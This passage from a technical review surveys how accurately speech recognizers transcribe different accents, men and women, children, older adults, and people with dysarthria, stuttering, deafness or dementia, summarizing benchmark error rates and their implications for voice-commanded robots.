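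The gap narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets. In one, the best system for Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap between Irish and southern British speakers grew again with the latest releases and ended close to its average for the whole period. With only sixteen systems, the comparison may have missed some gradual improvement. Because it uses the worst-served accent, it also shows the largest gaps.

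Newer systems were sometimes much worse. On one set of sentences spoken by people whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda, the WER of Meta's MMS was 65 points higher than that of an older version of Whisper, OpenAI's open recognizer. This compares two companies' products with different aims (MMS covers over a thousand languages), not successive versions of one product. Still, a robot maker who replaces one recognizer with a newer one should test the accents again. Developers often don't test accents. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered accent diversity at all.

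The best commercial systems now do considerably better with non-native speakers. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 systems on native and non-native English. Among the highlighted systems, the WER gap ranged from 2.15 points for ElevenLabs' Scribe to 8.04 points for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. The top ten systems had WERs between 4.38% and 6.96% on native speech, and between 6.58% and 12.96% on varieties such as Indian, Nigerian and Filipino English. The voice-AI company Hume AI built the benchmark from online videos, with only ten clips for each of 23 accents, so it is better suited to comparing broad groups than individual accents.

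An average WER for a broad group, such as "non-native" or "African" speakers, can overstate the error rate for some speakers and understate it for others. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found average WERs as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but above 25% on many systems for West and North African accents.

Models do not always transcribe native speakers more accurately than non-native speakers. *PAREDA* (2026) tested three models on recordings of people discussing research, and two of them transcribed Indian monologues more accurately than Australian ones.

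Speech recognition systems still make many errors on accented conversation. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives average word error rates for dialogue in 16 English accents: 28.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe, 23.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.3% for Whisper-large-v3 and 16.1%, or about one word in six, for the larger Qwen3-ASR model. The test is the Qwen3-ASR developer's own, which is a reason for caution about the ranking.

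Background noise may bring back differences in accuracy between accents that have disappeared in quiet conditions. In *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had a word error rate of about 7% for both American and Indian speakers and 9% for British speakers when there was no noise. With other people talking in the background, the rates rose to 27% for American, 43% for Indian and 34% for British speakers. The margins of error are 8 to 12 points, so the order of the accents is uncertain. A robot in a busy kitchen or on a factory floor will work in conditions closer to the noisy test.

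Most of these newer tests cover regional and non-native accents, so they don't show how much the 2020 gap in transcription accuracy between Black and white Americans has narrowed. They also measure only transcription, so a robot's success rate for each accent has to be tested separately.

### Single words

*CARB* (Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues, 2026) is the recent test closest to spoken commands. It uses recordings of 138 people from 54 countries reading short answers to questions. Eight recognizers transcribed the test portion, which has 88 speakers, with word error rates of 7% to 24% for sentences, 10% to 32% for phrases and 34% to 68% for single words.

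The overall word error rate (WER) understates how often the systems get single words wrong. Whisper-large-v3's WER was 13% across all the answers, but none of the eight systems scored below 34% on single words. Although single words make up 125 of the 222 answers in the test, each adds only one word to the total, so the average mostly reflects the sentences.

Recognizers would probably transcribe real commands more accurately than these single words. Al-Ali and colleagues based much of their script on answers that recognizers had previously got wrong, and they added easily confused pairs such as "species" and "spices". Distinguishing between ten commands is also easier than recognizing any word in English.

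The comparison between accents is more informative because everyone in the test read the same answers. Three English tutors rated the strength of each speaker's accent. The word error rate was roughly twice as high for speakers with heavy accents as for native speakers, with ratios between 1.4 and 2.3 depending on the system. Error rates were among the highest for speakers of Japanese, Chinese and Niger-Congo languages.

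To check whether heavily accented speakers were simply hard to understand, the three tutors judged every recording from two of the speakers. Whisper, the best of the eight, still made errors in about 40% of the recordings they considered acceptable. Two speakers are very few, and all three tutors agreed on only 68% of the recordings, but many of the errors occurred on speech that people found acceptable.

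### Recorded and synthetic voices

A developer can generate a hundred accented versions of "stop" in minutes, while finding a hundred people to say it takes weeks. For accented English, it is still largely unknown whether tests with generated speech produce the same results as tests with human speakers.

*Synthetic Twins* (2026) gives the best estimate, for Turkish, of how many real recordings a synthetic test set is worth when comparing speech recognizers. An ordinary synthetic set was worth about 10. Cloning the voices of real speakers, with cloning software chosen by checking it against a small real sample, raised this to between 70 and 122 on one collection of recordings. On another, it raised the number from 8 to 54. The study still recommends keeping some real recordings to choose the method and to report how well the synthetic set matches them.

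*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) is more encouraging. It cloned the voices of one American, one British and one Indian speaker and found much the same patterns of bias as with standard synthetic voices. However, it measured how models answered questions, and answers can differ between accents even when the transcripts are equally good. One speaker per accent also can't represent the variation within that accent, and similar results from two kinds of generated voice don't show that recordings of people would give the same results.

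Synthetic speech can also be easier to recognize than real speech, so testing with it could overstate a system's accuracy. For now, synthetic voices are useful for finding likely problems, but showing that a system works for Nigerian or Scottish speakers requires recordings of those speakers.

### Broader training data and accent adaptation

The obvious remedy is to train the recognizer on more of the speech it gets wrong. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a dialect classifier to select suitable recordings, then trained an existing recognizer further on them. This cut the word error rate for African American English by 7.7% and the disparity with mainstream American English by 38.9%, both in relative terms.

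The two numbers are compatible, although the second sounds much more impressive. Suppose the WER is 20% for one group and 16% for the other. A relative cut of 7.7% would lower the first to about 18.5%, closing more than a third of the four-point gap. A user in that group would see about three fewer errors in every 200 words.

Training a recognizer on equal amounts of data from each dialect doesn't guarantee that it will perform equally well on all of them. Mojarad and Tang cite an Irish-language recognizer that performed unequally across dialects even though its training data were balanced between them.

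Developers can train speech recognizers on synthetic accented speech when real recordings are scarce. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that this sometimes works mainly by exposing the recognizer to more varied pronunciations, not by teaching it a particular accent. It warns that simplified synthetic accents may miss much of the variety among real speakers and discusses when to balance them with real accented recordings.

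Another approach leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each accent. *Beyond WER* (2026) describes a system with separate adapters for three regions and a fourth for all other speakers. This keeps training for one accent from interfering with another, but the system has to select the right adapter. According to *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* (2026), existing systems that combine several specialized components either require the accent to be specified or don't reliably choose the right component. This is a serious problem for a shared robot, which may have to transcribe several accents within a minute.

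*Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models* (2026) avoids having to choose an accent. It uses six adapters for different types of speech sound, grouped by how the mouth produces them, and selects among them many times within each word. The idea is that accents differ in how they alter particular sounds, so what the network learns about a "t" in one accent may help with another. The WER on an accent held out of training was 12.3% lower, in relative terms, than with a single adapter. That would reduce a WER of 20% to about 17.5%. The gain is modest, but it doesn't require training recordings of that accent.

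Speech recognizers can also use context. Al-Ali and colleagues played the recognizers the question before the answer, which reduced the overall WER by 2% to 8%, with the largest gains for single words and for medium and heavy accents. But the recognizers also became more likely to transcribe the expected answer when the speaker gave a wrong one. Similarly, a robot set to favor the word "stop" may recognize more accented versions of it, but may also stop when somebody says "shop".

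## Transcribing high, low, young and old voices

Two people with the same accent can sound quite different reading the same sentence because their bodies differ. The vocal folds set the fundamental frequency of speech, which we hear as pitch. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) sorted a set of recordings by pitch into eight equal groups, with the lowest ranging from 84 to 104 hertz and the highest from 208 to 515 hertz.

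The vocal folds produce a sound that contains a fundamental frequency and its multiples, the harmonics. The vocal tract (the throat and mouth) strengthens the harmonics near its resonances. Phoneticians call these resonances formants, and listeners tell vowels apart mainly by the lowest two or three.

For a neutral vowel, the vocal tract behaves roughly like a tube that is closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. If *L* is its length and *c* the speed of sound (about 350 meters per second in warm, moist air), the *n*th resonance is

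$$F_n = \frac{(2n-1)\,c}{4L}$$

| Example | Length of tube | First resonance | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 17.5 cm | 500 Hz | 1,500 Hz | 2,500 Hz |
| Woman | 14.5 cm | 603 Hz | 1,810 Hz | 3,017 Hz |
| Schoolchild | 12.5 cm | 700 Hz | 2,100 Hz | 3,500 Hz |

Pitch and vocal-tract length are separate properties, since a singer can go up an octave without shortening the vocal tract. But people with higher voices tend to have shorter vocal tracts, so comparing men with women can't show which property causes a transcription error.

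As children grow, the vocal tract lengthens and the resonances fall, and at puberty boys' pitch drops sharply. Besides the higher resonances, *Transfer Learning from Adult to Children for Speech Recognition* (2018) lists two difficulties with children's speech: a child pronounces the same sound less consistently than an adult does, and children of different ages differ a lot from each other. In old age, voices tend to become weaker and rougher. Women's pitch often falls and men's may rise, so the difference between them shrinks.

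### How these differences reach the recognizer

A recognizer usually starts from the energy in each frequency band. The first resonance of a man's vowel is a little above 500 hertz in "bed" and closer to 700 in "bad". A child's "bed" may have its first resonance where a man's "bad" does, so the recognizer has to infer from the other resonances, or from the neighboring words, that the speaker is small.

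Pitch also affects these measurements. A voice at 100 hertz has a harmonic every 100 hertz, close enough together to show the shape of each resonance. A voice at 350 hertz has harmonics at 350, 700 and 1,050 hertz, so a resonance at 500 hertz has no harmonic to strengthen. The low-frequency bands are narrow, so they partly record where the harmonics fall. Many small detectors use a compressed summary that smooths out much of this pattern, but less well for high voices.

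Cheap microphones and phone lines that cut off sound above 4,000 hertz add to the problem. In the tube example, this cutoff removes the child's fourth resonance, at 4,900 hertz, but not the man's, at 3,500. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* also cites evidence that the compression used in phone calls degrades women's speech more than men's.

Older recognizers for children often used vocal-tract length normalization, which estimates how far a speaker's resonances are shifted and rescales the frequencies to compensate. For example, multiplying the schoolchild's resonant frequencies by 5/7 gives the man's. But a single scaling factor can't correct for a child who says the same vowel differently each time.

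### Gaps between men and women

Several early studies of English and French found more errors in transcribing women's speech, often because the training data included too few women. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* that this was not a general rule. They tested Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on three datasets covering 19 languages. On two of the datasets, both models transcribed women more accurately on average. On the third, Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, some languages had large gaps in favor of women and others in favor of men.

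They also compared men with speakers who identified as neither male nor female, across five languages. In relative terms, Whisper's word error rate (WER) was 37% higher for these speakers than for men in German, but no different in English. SeamlessM4T's WER was 53% higher for them in Catalan. There were only 8 to 86 recordings per language, so more are needed before drawing firm conclusions.

More recent results are still mixed. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested 12 systems on Dutch and Flemish speakers and found only one statistically significant gender gap. It was for Whisper-large-v3 on Dutch teenagers, and the effect was negligible. Individual gaps reached 11.7 points, however, and a test on small groups can miss a real difference.

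*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports two different results for the same nine speech recognizers. The table shows three of the recognizers. Fair-Speech is a dataset that Meta built from commands spoken by 593 people in the United States.

| Recognizer | Common Voice, women | Common Voice, men | Fair-Speech, women | Fair-Speech, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
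| Whisper-large-v3 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 6.8% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 8.6% | 7.7% | 4.6% | 9.1% |

Ginjala and colleagues suggest that Fair-Speech reveals an effect of the voice itself because everyone read the same sentences, whereas the mixed sentences in Common Voice hide it. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) offers a more convincing explanation. The men in Fair-Speech are far more likely than the women to be African American, and recognizers make more errors on African American speakers. When Herron and colleagues compared men and women matched on ethnicity, age, first language and social background, the overall gap between the sexes disappeared. They also describe the speakers as saying commands, not reading them. If so, the wording may have varied between speakers.

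A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. On Fair-Speech, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and about 3% for most other groups. If gender made no difference, and 60% of the men and 15% of the women were Black, the WER would be 6.3% for men and 3.8% for women. For this effect to explain the whole measured gap, about 70% of the men and almost none of the women would have to be Black, so something else may also contribute.

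Error rates may differ between men and women within a single group of speakers. Mojarad and Tang studied only African American speakers, and men had a higher word error rate than women in every analysis and on every system, though the difference was often not statistically significant. Koenecke and colleagues had also found a large gap between Black men and Black women. Matched comparisons can miss such a pattern when few people share each combination of attributes. In the matched comparisons by Herron and colleagues, some groups of women had much higher error rates than the corresponding men, and some had much lower ones.

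Results for non-native English are similar. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) found slightly higher error rates for men than for women on every system, averaging 6.9% against 5.3%, but the difference was not significant. The gap was largest among Vietnamese speakers, at 18.1% for men and 10.5% for women. A developer therefore can't assume that a system will make more errors with either men or women, and needs to compare their error rates within each accent and dialect.

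Balancing the training data does not reliably close the accuracy gap between men and women. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) varied the share of women in the training set. The gap in word error rate (WER) was smallest, at 0.06 points, when the set included no women, but neither men nor women got their best results from that model. The gap was 1.47 points with 10% women and 1.89 points with only women. The lowest overall WER, 7.58%, came from a training set that was 70% women.

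### Is pitch the cause?

The evidence that a high or low pitch in itself causes transcription errors is weak, because very few studies come close to testing it directly. A direct test would transcribe a recording, change only its pitch and transcribe it again, then do the same changing only the resonances. The speaker, words and room would stay the same throughout.

Attanasio and colleagues looked instead for a statistical connection between voice features and the gender gap in errors. Men and women differed in pitch in every language, and usually in loudness and speaking rate too, but these differences seldom predicted the gap. The only strong correlation with pitch was for SeamlessM4T on speeches from the European Parliament. Across individual sentences, the three features together explained only about 3% of the variation in error rates on average. This counts against pitch as a general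 explanation of the gender gap. But the study compared different people saying different things, so it doesn't rule out that raising one person's pitch would cause errors.

*Speech Robust Bench* (2024) tests recognizers on distorted recordings, including some with the pitch shifted up or down by between a quarter of an octave and a full octave. A shift of a full octave up turns a voice at 120 hertz into one at 240. If accuracy drops, the cause could be the new pitch or the damage done by the editing. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, which studied gender discrimination by audio-language models, found that the pitch-shifting software changed the results even when the shift was too small to hear. The study therefore ran the unshifted voices through the same software with a negligible shift and used those as the baseline. A transcription study would need the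 same precaution.

Changing the resonances is even harder. *HiFi-Glot* (2024) simulates a longer or shorter vocal tract by multiplying the first three formants by the same factor, between 0.7 and 1.3. Listeners found the altered speech less natural than the original recordings, although the method outperformed two older ones. This unnaturalness might also make the speech harder for a recognizer to transcribe.

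The best hint that resonances (formants) matter comes from training. *No Pitch Left Behind* (2023) made up for a shortage of women's recordings by converting some training voices from one gender's range to the other's. Shifting both pitch and formants cut the WER for women by a relative 9.87% on one test set and 7.11% on another, compared with 6.23% and 4.47% for shifting pitch alone. Men gained almost nothing from the formant shift. More than a third of the benefit for women therefore depended on formants, and a test that changes only pitch would miss that part of the difference between voices.

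### Children

In 2017, James Kennedy and colleagues published a test of speech recognition for robots that talk with young children. They recorded 11 pupils, with an average age of 4.9, at an English primary school. Most of the recognizers didn't get a single utterance right. In *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), Janssens, Verhelst and colleagues ran newer recognizers on the same recordings. They used 50 sentences that the children had repeated after an adult and 222 from the children's own retelling of a picture book.

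| Recognizer | Exactly right | Right, allowing small grammatical differences | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2017 | 7.5% | 20.3% | Not reported |
| Google, 2024 | 9.6% | 14.7% | 49.0% |
| Microsoft Azure, 2024 | 23.5% | 43.0% | 30.3% |
| Whisper-large-v3, 2024 | 36.8% | 60.3% | 21.3% |

Janssens and colleagues consider 60.3% usable for conversation, since other software can often repair the remaining mistakes. But their results for single words are more relevant to a command such as "stop". When the children said numbers from one to ten, Azure and Whisper got only about half of them right, and Google got 17% right. The recordings lasted about a second on average, and the software often detected no speech in them.

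Giving the recognizer information about the likely speech helped a lot. With a prompt that made it more likely to output a number, Whisper-large-v3 got 72% of the numbers right, and the smaller Whisper-medium got 88%. When the researchers supplied the five possible sentences in advance, Whisper made almost no mistakes. A robot that accepts only a few commands could use the same method, though it might mistake other speech for a command.

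Recordings from the NAO robot's noisy built-in microphones gave significantly worse results than those from a studio or portable microphone. For a young child, whose speech is already hard to recognize, a separate microphone may be a cheaper improvement than a new speech recognizer.

*Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (Ying, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) shows how broad the category "children" is by reporting word error rates for three age bands. OWSM is an open recognizer trained on 180,000 hours of public recordings.

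| Recognizer | Age 4–7 | Age 8–10 | Age 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, unchanged | 39.1% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| Whisper-large, unchanged | 43.9% | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| OWSM, trained further on children | 9.0% | 7.3% | 1.8% |
| New model, trained only on children | 10.5% | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| The same, with extra weight on ages 4–7 and 11–15 | 7.8% | 10.0% | 2.3% |

The sharp improvement after age seven fits earlier research, cited in *Kid-Whisper* (2023), suggesting that recognizers could reach adult-like accuracy from about fourth grade. For the youngest children, the larger Whisper model did worse than the medium one. Training on children's speech helps far more than using a larger model. Repeating the youngest children's recordings four times in the training data, and the oldest children's twice, lowered the WER in all three age bands.

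However, the columns differ in more than age, because the children were doing different things. Many of the recordings for ages 8 to 10 are conversations with a virtual science tutor, while the other bands come from datasets with a lot of scripted speech. Ying and colleagues also removed tutor recordings on which an earlier Whisper model had a WER above 50%. This makes Whisper look better for ages 8 to 10, and it may be why Whisper seems to get worse again for teenagers. They also removed tutor recordings with fewer than three words, so that part of the test doesn't measure how well Whisper transcribes one-word commands. In the scripted recordings, the reference transcript is the script, so if a child misreads "house" as "horse" and the software writes "horse", that counts as an error.

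For children below school age, results depend heavily on the recording. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a system with a WER of 18% for children aged three to five, compared with 12% for adults in the same dataset. In recordings made at home with head-mounted cameras, the WER ranged from 21% to 111% for children and was highest for the youngest. It was 30% to 37% for adults, so the homes were difficult places to record.

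Error rates also depend on the language and the task. In *Arabic Little STT* (2025), Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 66% on Arabic-speaking children, and its faster "turbo" version had 125%. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) reports a much lower WER for children reading aloud, about 9%, or 8.1% with a suitable prompt. A claim that a robot "works with children" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the children's age, their language and what they were asked to say.

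*Automated Speech Intelligibility Assessment Using AI-Based Transcription in Children* compared software with three untrained listeners. For children with normal hearing, the listeners' word error rates were 15.2%, 15.9% and 19.2%, and the software's was 20.5%. Much of the error in that test came from speech that the listeners also misunderstood. Developmental conditions can affect error rates more than age does. In *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026), error rates rose with the severity of autism symptoms, but at the same severity they were similar for children above and below eight.

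### Healthy older adults

Many tests that report results by age stop before old age. The oldest band in Fair-Speech is 46 to 65. Ginjala and colleagues found that, of the four age bands, this one had the highest WER with Whisper-large-v3 (11.4%) and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2.8%). Herron and colleagues point out that voices change little in middle age, so large differences between middle-aged groups probably mean the groups differ in some other way. In their matched comparison, both the age gap and the gender gap disappeared.

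The Dutch study by Zhang and colleagues includes older adults. All 12 systems recognized native Dutch teenagers best, and in read speech they did significantly worse on older adults and even worse on children. The largest gap between age groups was 16.1 points, compared with 41.4 points between native and non-native speakers. But in Flemish read speech, most of the systems made fewer errors on older adults than on teenagers.

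Regional accent may explain part of the Dutch result. Every system made significantly more errors on older readers from the southern edge of the country than on older readers from the northern edge, but no system showed a significant regional gap among teenagers. Older people may have kept stronger local accents. If so, a comparison by age alone would attribute errors caused by accent to age.

When the Dutch speakers talked to a machine instead of reading aloud, most systems no longer did significantly better on older adults than on children. Spontaneous speech is generally harder to transcribe, and unfamiliarity with voice assistants may also have added hesitations and restarts. All the systems made more errors on sentences of fewer than five words, which include most commands.

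*Accuracy of Speech-to-Text Transcription in a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Older Adults* tested whether transcription errors had practical consequences by comparing scores from automatic and manual transcripts for people aged 60 to 69, 70 to 79, and 80 or over. The average difference was large enough to matter (half a standard deviation or more) only for people aged 80 or over, and only in a task that involved recalling words by category. However, a transcription error that hardly affects a test score could still change the meaning of a spoken command.

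Averages can also hide occasional failures. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) tested recognizers on older Dutch adults talking to a health chatbot and found that some inputs still produced a high word error rate.

To measure the effect of age, researchers would need to compare younger and older people of similar health, hearing, accent and experience with the device. Otherwise, they could mistake the effects of illness for those of age. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026), for example, links dementia to lower accuracy (see the section on disability and illness). Hearing loss can cause errors even when the voice is clear, because a person who misses the device's prompt may start speaking too late or talk over it. A few practice commands before the test, and a light that shows when the device is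 listening, would help researchers separate these problems from errors caused by the sound of an older voice.

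## Transcribing speech affected by disability or illness

Ordinary aging has a modest effect on transcription compared with some illnesses and disabilities. Recognizers that transcribe most healthy adults almost perfectly can get half the words wrong when a speaker has severe dysarthria. Some commands also fail without a recognizer error, because the device stops listening too soon or never detects that anyone spoke.

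### Dysarthria

In dysarthria, the tongue and lips often don't reach their positions in time, so consonants blur and "stop" may sound closer to "sop". *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) also lists distorted vowels, a nasal sound and an uneven speaking rate. Common causes are cerebral palsy, stroke, Parkinson's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyzes the muscles. In Parkinson's disease, the voice is typically quiet and flat in pitch, and often breathy or even whispered, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025).

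Many systems first run a speech detector and pass on only the sound it classifies as speech, so a whispery voice may never reach the recognizer. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a dictation system built on a Qwen model left out 32.2% of whispered words, but only 5.7% with a less strict speech detector. The test used deliberate whispering, not the speech of people with Parkinson's disease, but the result suggests checking the detector first when words are missing from a transcript.

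Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on phrases and sentences from eight people with dysarthria.

| Severity | Speakers | Best service, WER | Worst service, WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Newer models may do better. The percentages are also rough because there were so few speakers. Within the severe group, the average word error rate (WER) across services was 49.3% for one person and 77.5% for another. The researchers also removed recordings of fewer than three words, such as "stop", so the good results for mild dysarthria may not hold for one-word commands.

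GPT-4o sometimes produced text in another language when it processed severely dysarthric speech. Instructing it to transcribe the speech word for word in English lowered its word error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%. Similar instructions did not consistently help Google's Gemini models and sometimes made their results worse.

A system's accuracy on typical speech doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on dysarthric speech. Zhang and colleagues tested their 12 systems on recordings of a 35-year-old Dutch man with severe dysarthria. Google's Chirp 2, the most accurate system on the other Dutch and Flemish speakers, was the least accurate on his speech, partly because it inserted many words he hadn't said. For a robot, inserted words can be worse than missing ones because they might form a valid command.

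Training recognizers on dysarthric speech makes them considerably more accurate. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) further trained NVIDIA's public recognizer Parakeet on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people with speech impairments. They tested it on 124 other people, grouped by how many errors Whisper made on their speech. The table shows the character error rate (CER), which is like the WER but counts characters instead of words, for sentences that weren't in the training data.

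| Whisper's CER | Speakers | Parakeet before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

The people whom recognizers understood least gained the most, though nearly a third of the characters in their transcripts were still wrong.

For new speakers, the trained model's CER was 2.6% on sentences that other people had said in the training data and 6.4% on new sentences. Before training, Parakeet had done worse on the repeated sentences, many of which were short commands, than on the new ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that tests with familiar sentences overstate accuracy. The result is also encouraging for robots with a fixed list of commands, because developers can collect recordings of exactly those commands from many people with dysarthria.

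### Stuttering

People who stutter may repeat sounds or words ("st-st-stop"), stretch a sound ("ssstop") or block, meaning they try to speak but the word won't come out. Repetitions mostly cause errors in the speech recognizer, while blocks cause errors in the endpointer, the part of the system that detects when a speaker has finished.

The clearest evidence comes from Apple's *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which collected voice-assistant commands from 91 people who stutter. With Apple's standard recognizer, the average word error rate (WER) was 4.8% for people with a mild stutter, 13.6% for a moderate one and 49.2% for a severe one. The assistant chose the wrong action for 4.9%, 7.3% and 18.4% of these groups' commands. These rates are well below the WER for moderate and severe stutters because the assistant could often identify the request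 from a flawed transcript.

A closer analysis covered 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. Four fifths of the transcription errors were extra words, as when a repeated first syllable of "become" was transcribed as separate words. WERs were much higher for people who often repeated parts of words (a correlation of 0.85) but had no clear connection with how often people blocked. People who blocked often were the most likely to be cut off (a correlation of 0.64).

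Apple had set its endpointer, which detects when a speaker has finished, to cut off 3% of commands from the general population. It cut off 23.8% of the commands from 41 people who stutter, and more than half of the commands from seven of them. The researchers then tried thresholds based on the speech of other people who stutter.

| Threshold chosen for | Commands cut off | Median delay after speech | Delay exceeded in 5% of cases |
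|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

A powered wheelchair moving at one meter per second would travel about 45 centimeters during the first median delay and more than two meters during the third. A single threshold for all commands is therefore a bad idea on a moving machine. It would make more sense to act on "stop" as soon as the recognizer outputs it and keep the long wait for commands such as "turn left at the door".

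Endpointers can also use the speaker's words. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) notes that "I want to..." is clearly unfinished, yet a fixed silence limit of about half a second would end the turn there. In *TurnBench* (2026), endpointers that relied only on sound interrupted too readily, and those that also used language did better. In *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) got their best timing-based results on Turkish conversations by combining the words with the speaker's timing.

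I would expect this to help people who block, but not to solve the problem.

Apple's endpointer, which detects when a speaker has finished, factored in how likely a word was to be the last one, but it still cut off nearly a quarter of the commands. This kind of estimate can fail because "Turn left" is a complete command even when the speaker is still trying to say "at the door".

Transcription errors were easier to reduce. Lea and colleagues adjusted Apple's recognizer to favor likely word sequences and penalize extra words, which lowered the word error rate for the 41 people from 25.4% to 12.4%. Deleting leftover repetitions from the transcripts lowered it further to 9.9%.

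The choice of recognizer also matters, and published error rates can make the wrong one look best. A transcript of stuttered speech can include only the words the person meant ("I want to go") or every sound they made ("I I want to uhm go"). Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognizers both ways on interviews with people who stutter. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 captured the intended words best, with a word error rate of 13.9%. The recognizer that captured every repetition best had an error rate of 17.2% on that task but 27.4% on the intended words. It would be a poor choice for a robot, which needs the intended words.

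Most collections of stuttered speech come from laboratory tasks such as reading aloud, according to *Cripping AI* (2026). Outside the laboratory, some people who stutter avoid a block by switching to a different word. They can't do this with a device that has one fixed wake word and accepts only one word for each action. Accepting "halt" and "wait" as well as "stop" would restore that option.

### Deaf speech

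People use the sound of their voice to control their pitch, loudness and pronunciation. Without clear feedback, some deaf people speak with unusual pitch or volume. *Vowel production of Mandarin-speaking hearing aid users* lists other common effects of hearing loss, including nasal speech, a slow rate and difficulty distinguishing consonants that differ only in whether the vocal folds vibrate, so "back" may sound like "pack". Sevich, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Production Intelligibility Is Associated with Speech Recognition*, write that the limited sound from a cochlear implant can make a speaker's vowels more alike, which could make "left" sound more like "lift".

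These changes mainly affect how the recognizer links sounds to words, and it can learn new links from a few examples. Wu and Jain's *EvolveCaptions* (2025) describes a captioning system that hearing people correct during a conversation. The software uses the corrections to write short phrases containing the difficult sounds, the deaf speaker records them, and the recognizer trains on the recordings. In a preliminary test, four rounds of this reduced the WER from 53% to 27%. In the main study, also titled *EvolveCaptions* (2025), the WER fell for all 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants within an hour, after an average of five minutes of recording.

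In Voiceitt's own pilot, deaf participants averaged an even lower word error rate of 8% after training the software with 200 recordings, according to Speech Technology's *Voiceitt Validates Voice AI for Deaf Users*.

### Dementia and mild cognitive impairment

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, by Michelle Cohn, Alyssa Lanzi and colleagues, appeared in February 2026. The researchers used recordings of 83 older Americans reading a fixed list of commands to Amazon's Alexa over a video call. They transcribed 29 of the commands with the "small" and "medium" versions of Whisper, which can both run on a laptop.

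| Group | Speakers | Average age | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 30 | 71 | About 12% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 28 | 72 | About 14% |
| Dementia | 25 | 78 | 32% |

The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. However, those two groups were based on a short screening test, not a clinical diagnosis. Reading from a script may also have hidden difficulties with finding words.

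People with dementia were older on average, but the gap between them and people with normal cognition was still 14 points after accounting for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants. The study's estimates imply a gap of about 25 points for smart-home commands, such as "turn off the bedroom light", 12 points for questions and 5 for reminders. One possible reason is that many smart-home commands, such as "Alexa, pause", are shorter than the reminders.

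Cohn and colleagues also measured the sound of each command. Speakers with dementia talked more slowly, more quietly and at a lower pitch. Their voices had more shimmer, which is variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. Low volume, high shimmer and, surprisingly, less time spent pausing predicted a higher WER. The researchers suggest that people with dementia may have left too short a pause between "Alexa" and the command.

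A difference of one standard deviation in any of the three features changed the word error rate by only one or two points, so most of the gap remains unexplained. Low volume caused errors mainly with the small model. The medium model also reduced errors most for people with dementia, so a larger model might narrow the gap further.

The sample left out some of the people who would find the device hardest to use. The researchers excluded four people with severe impairment, who struggled to read the commands in full. Two of them had very few usable recordings because they had trouble saying the wake word. For such users, Cohn and colleagues suggest a physical or on-screen button as an alternative.

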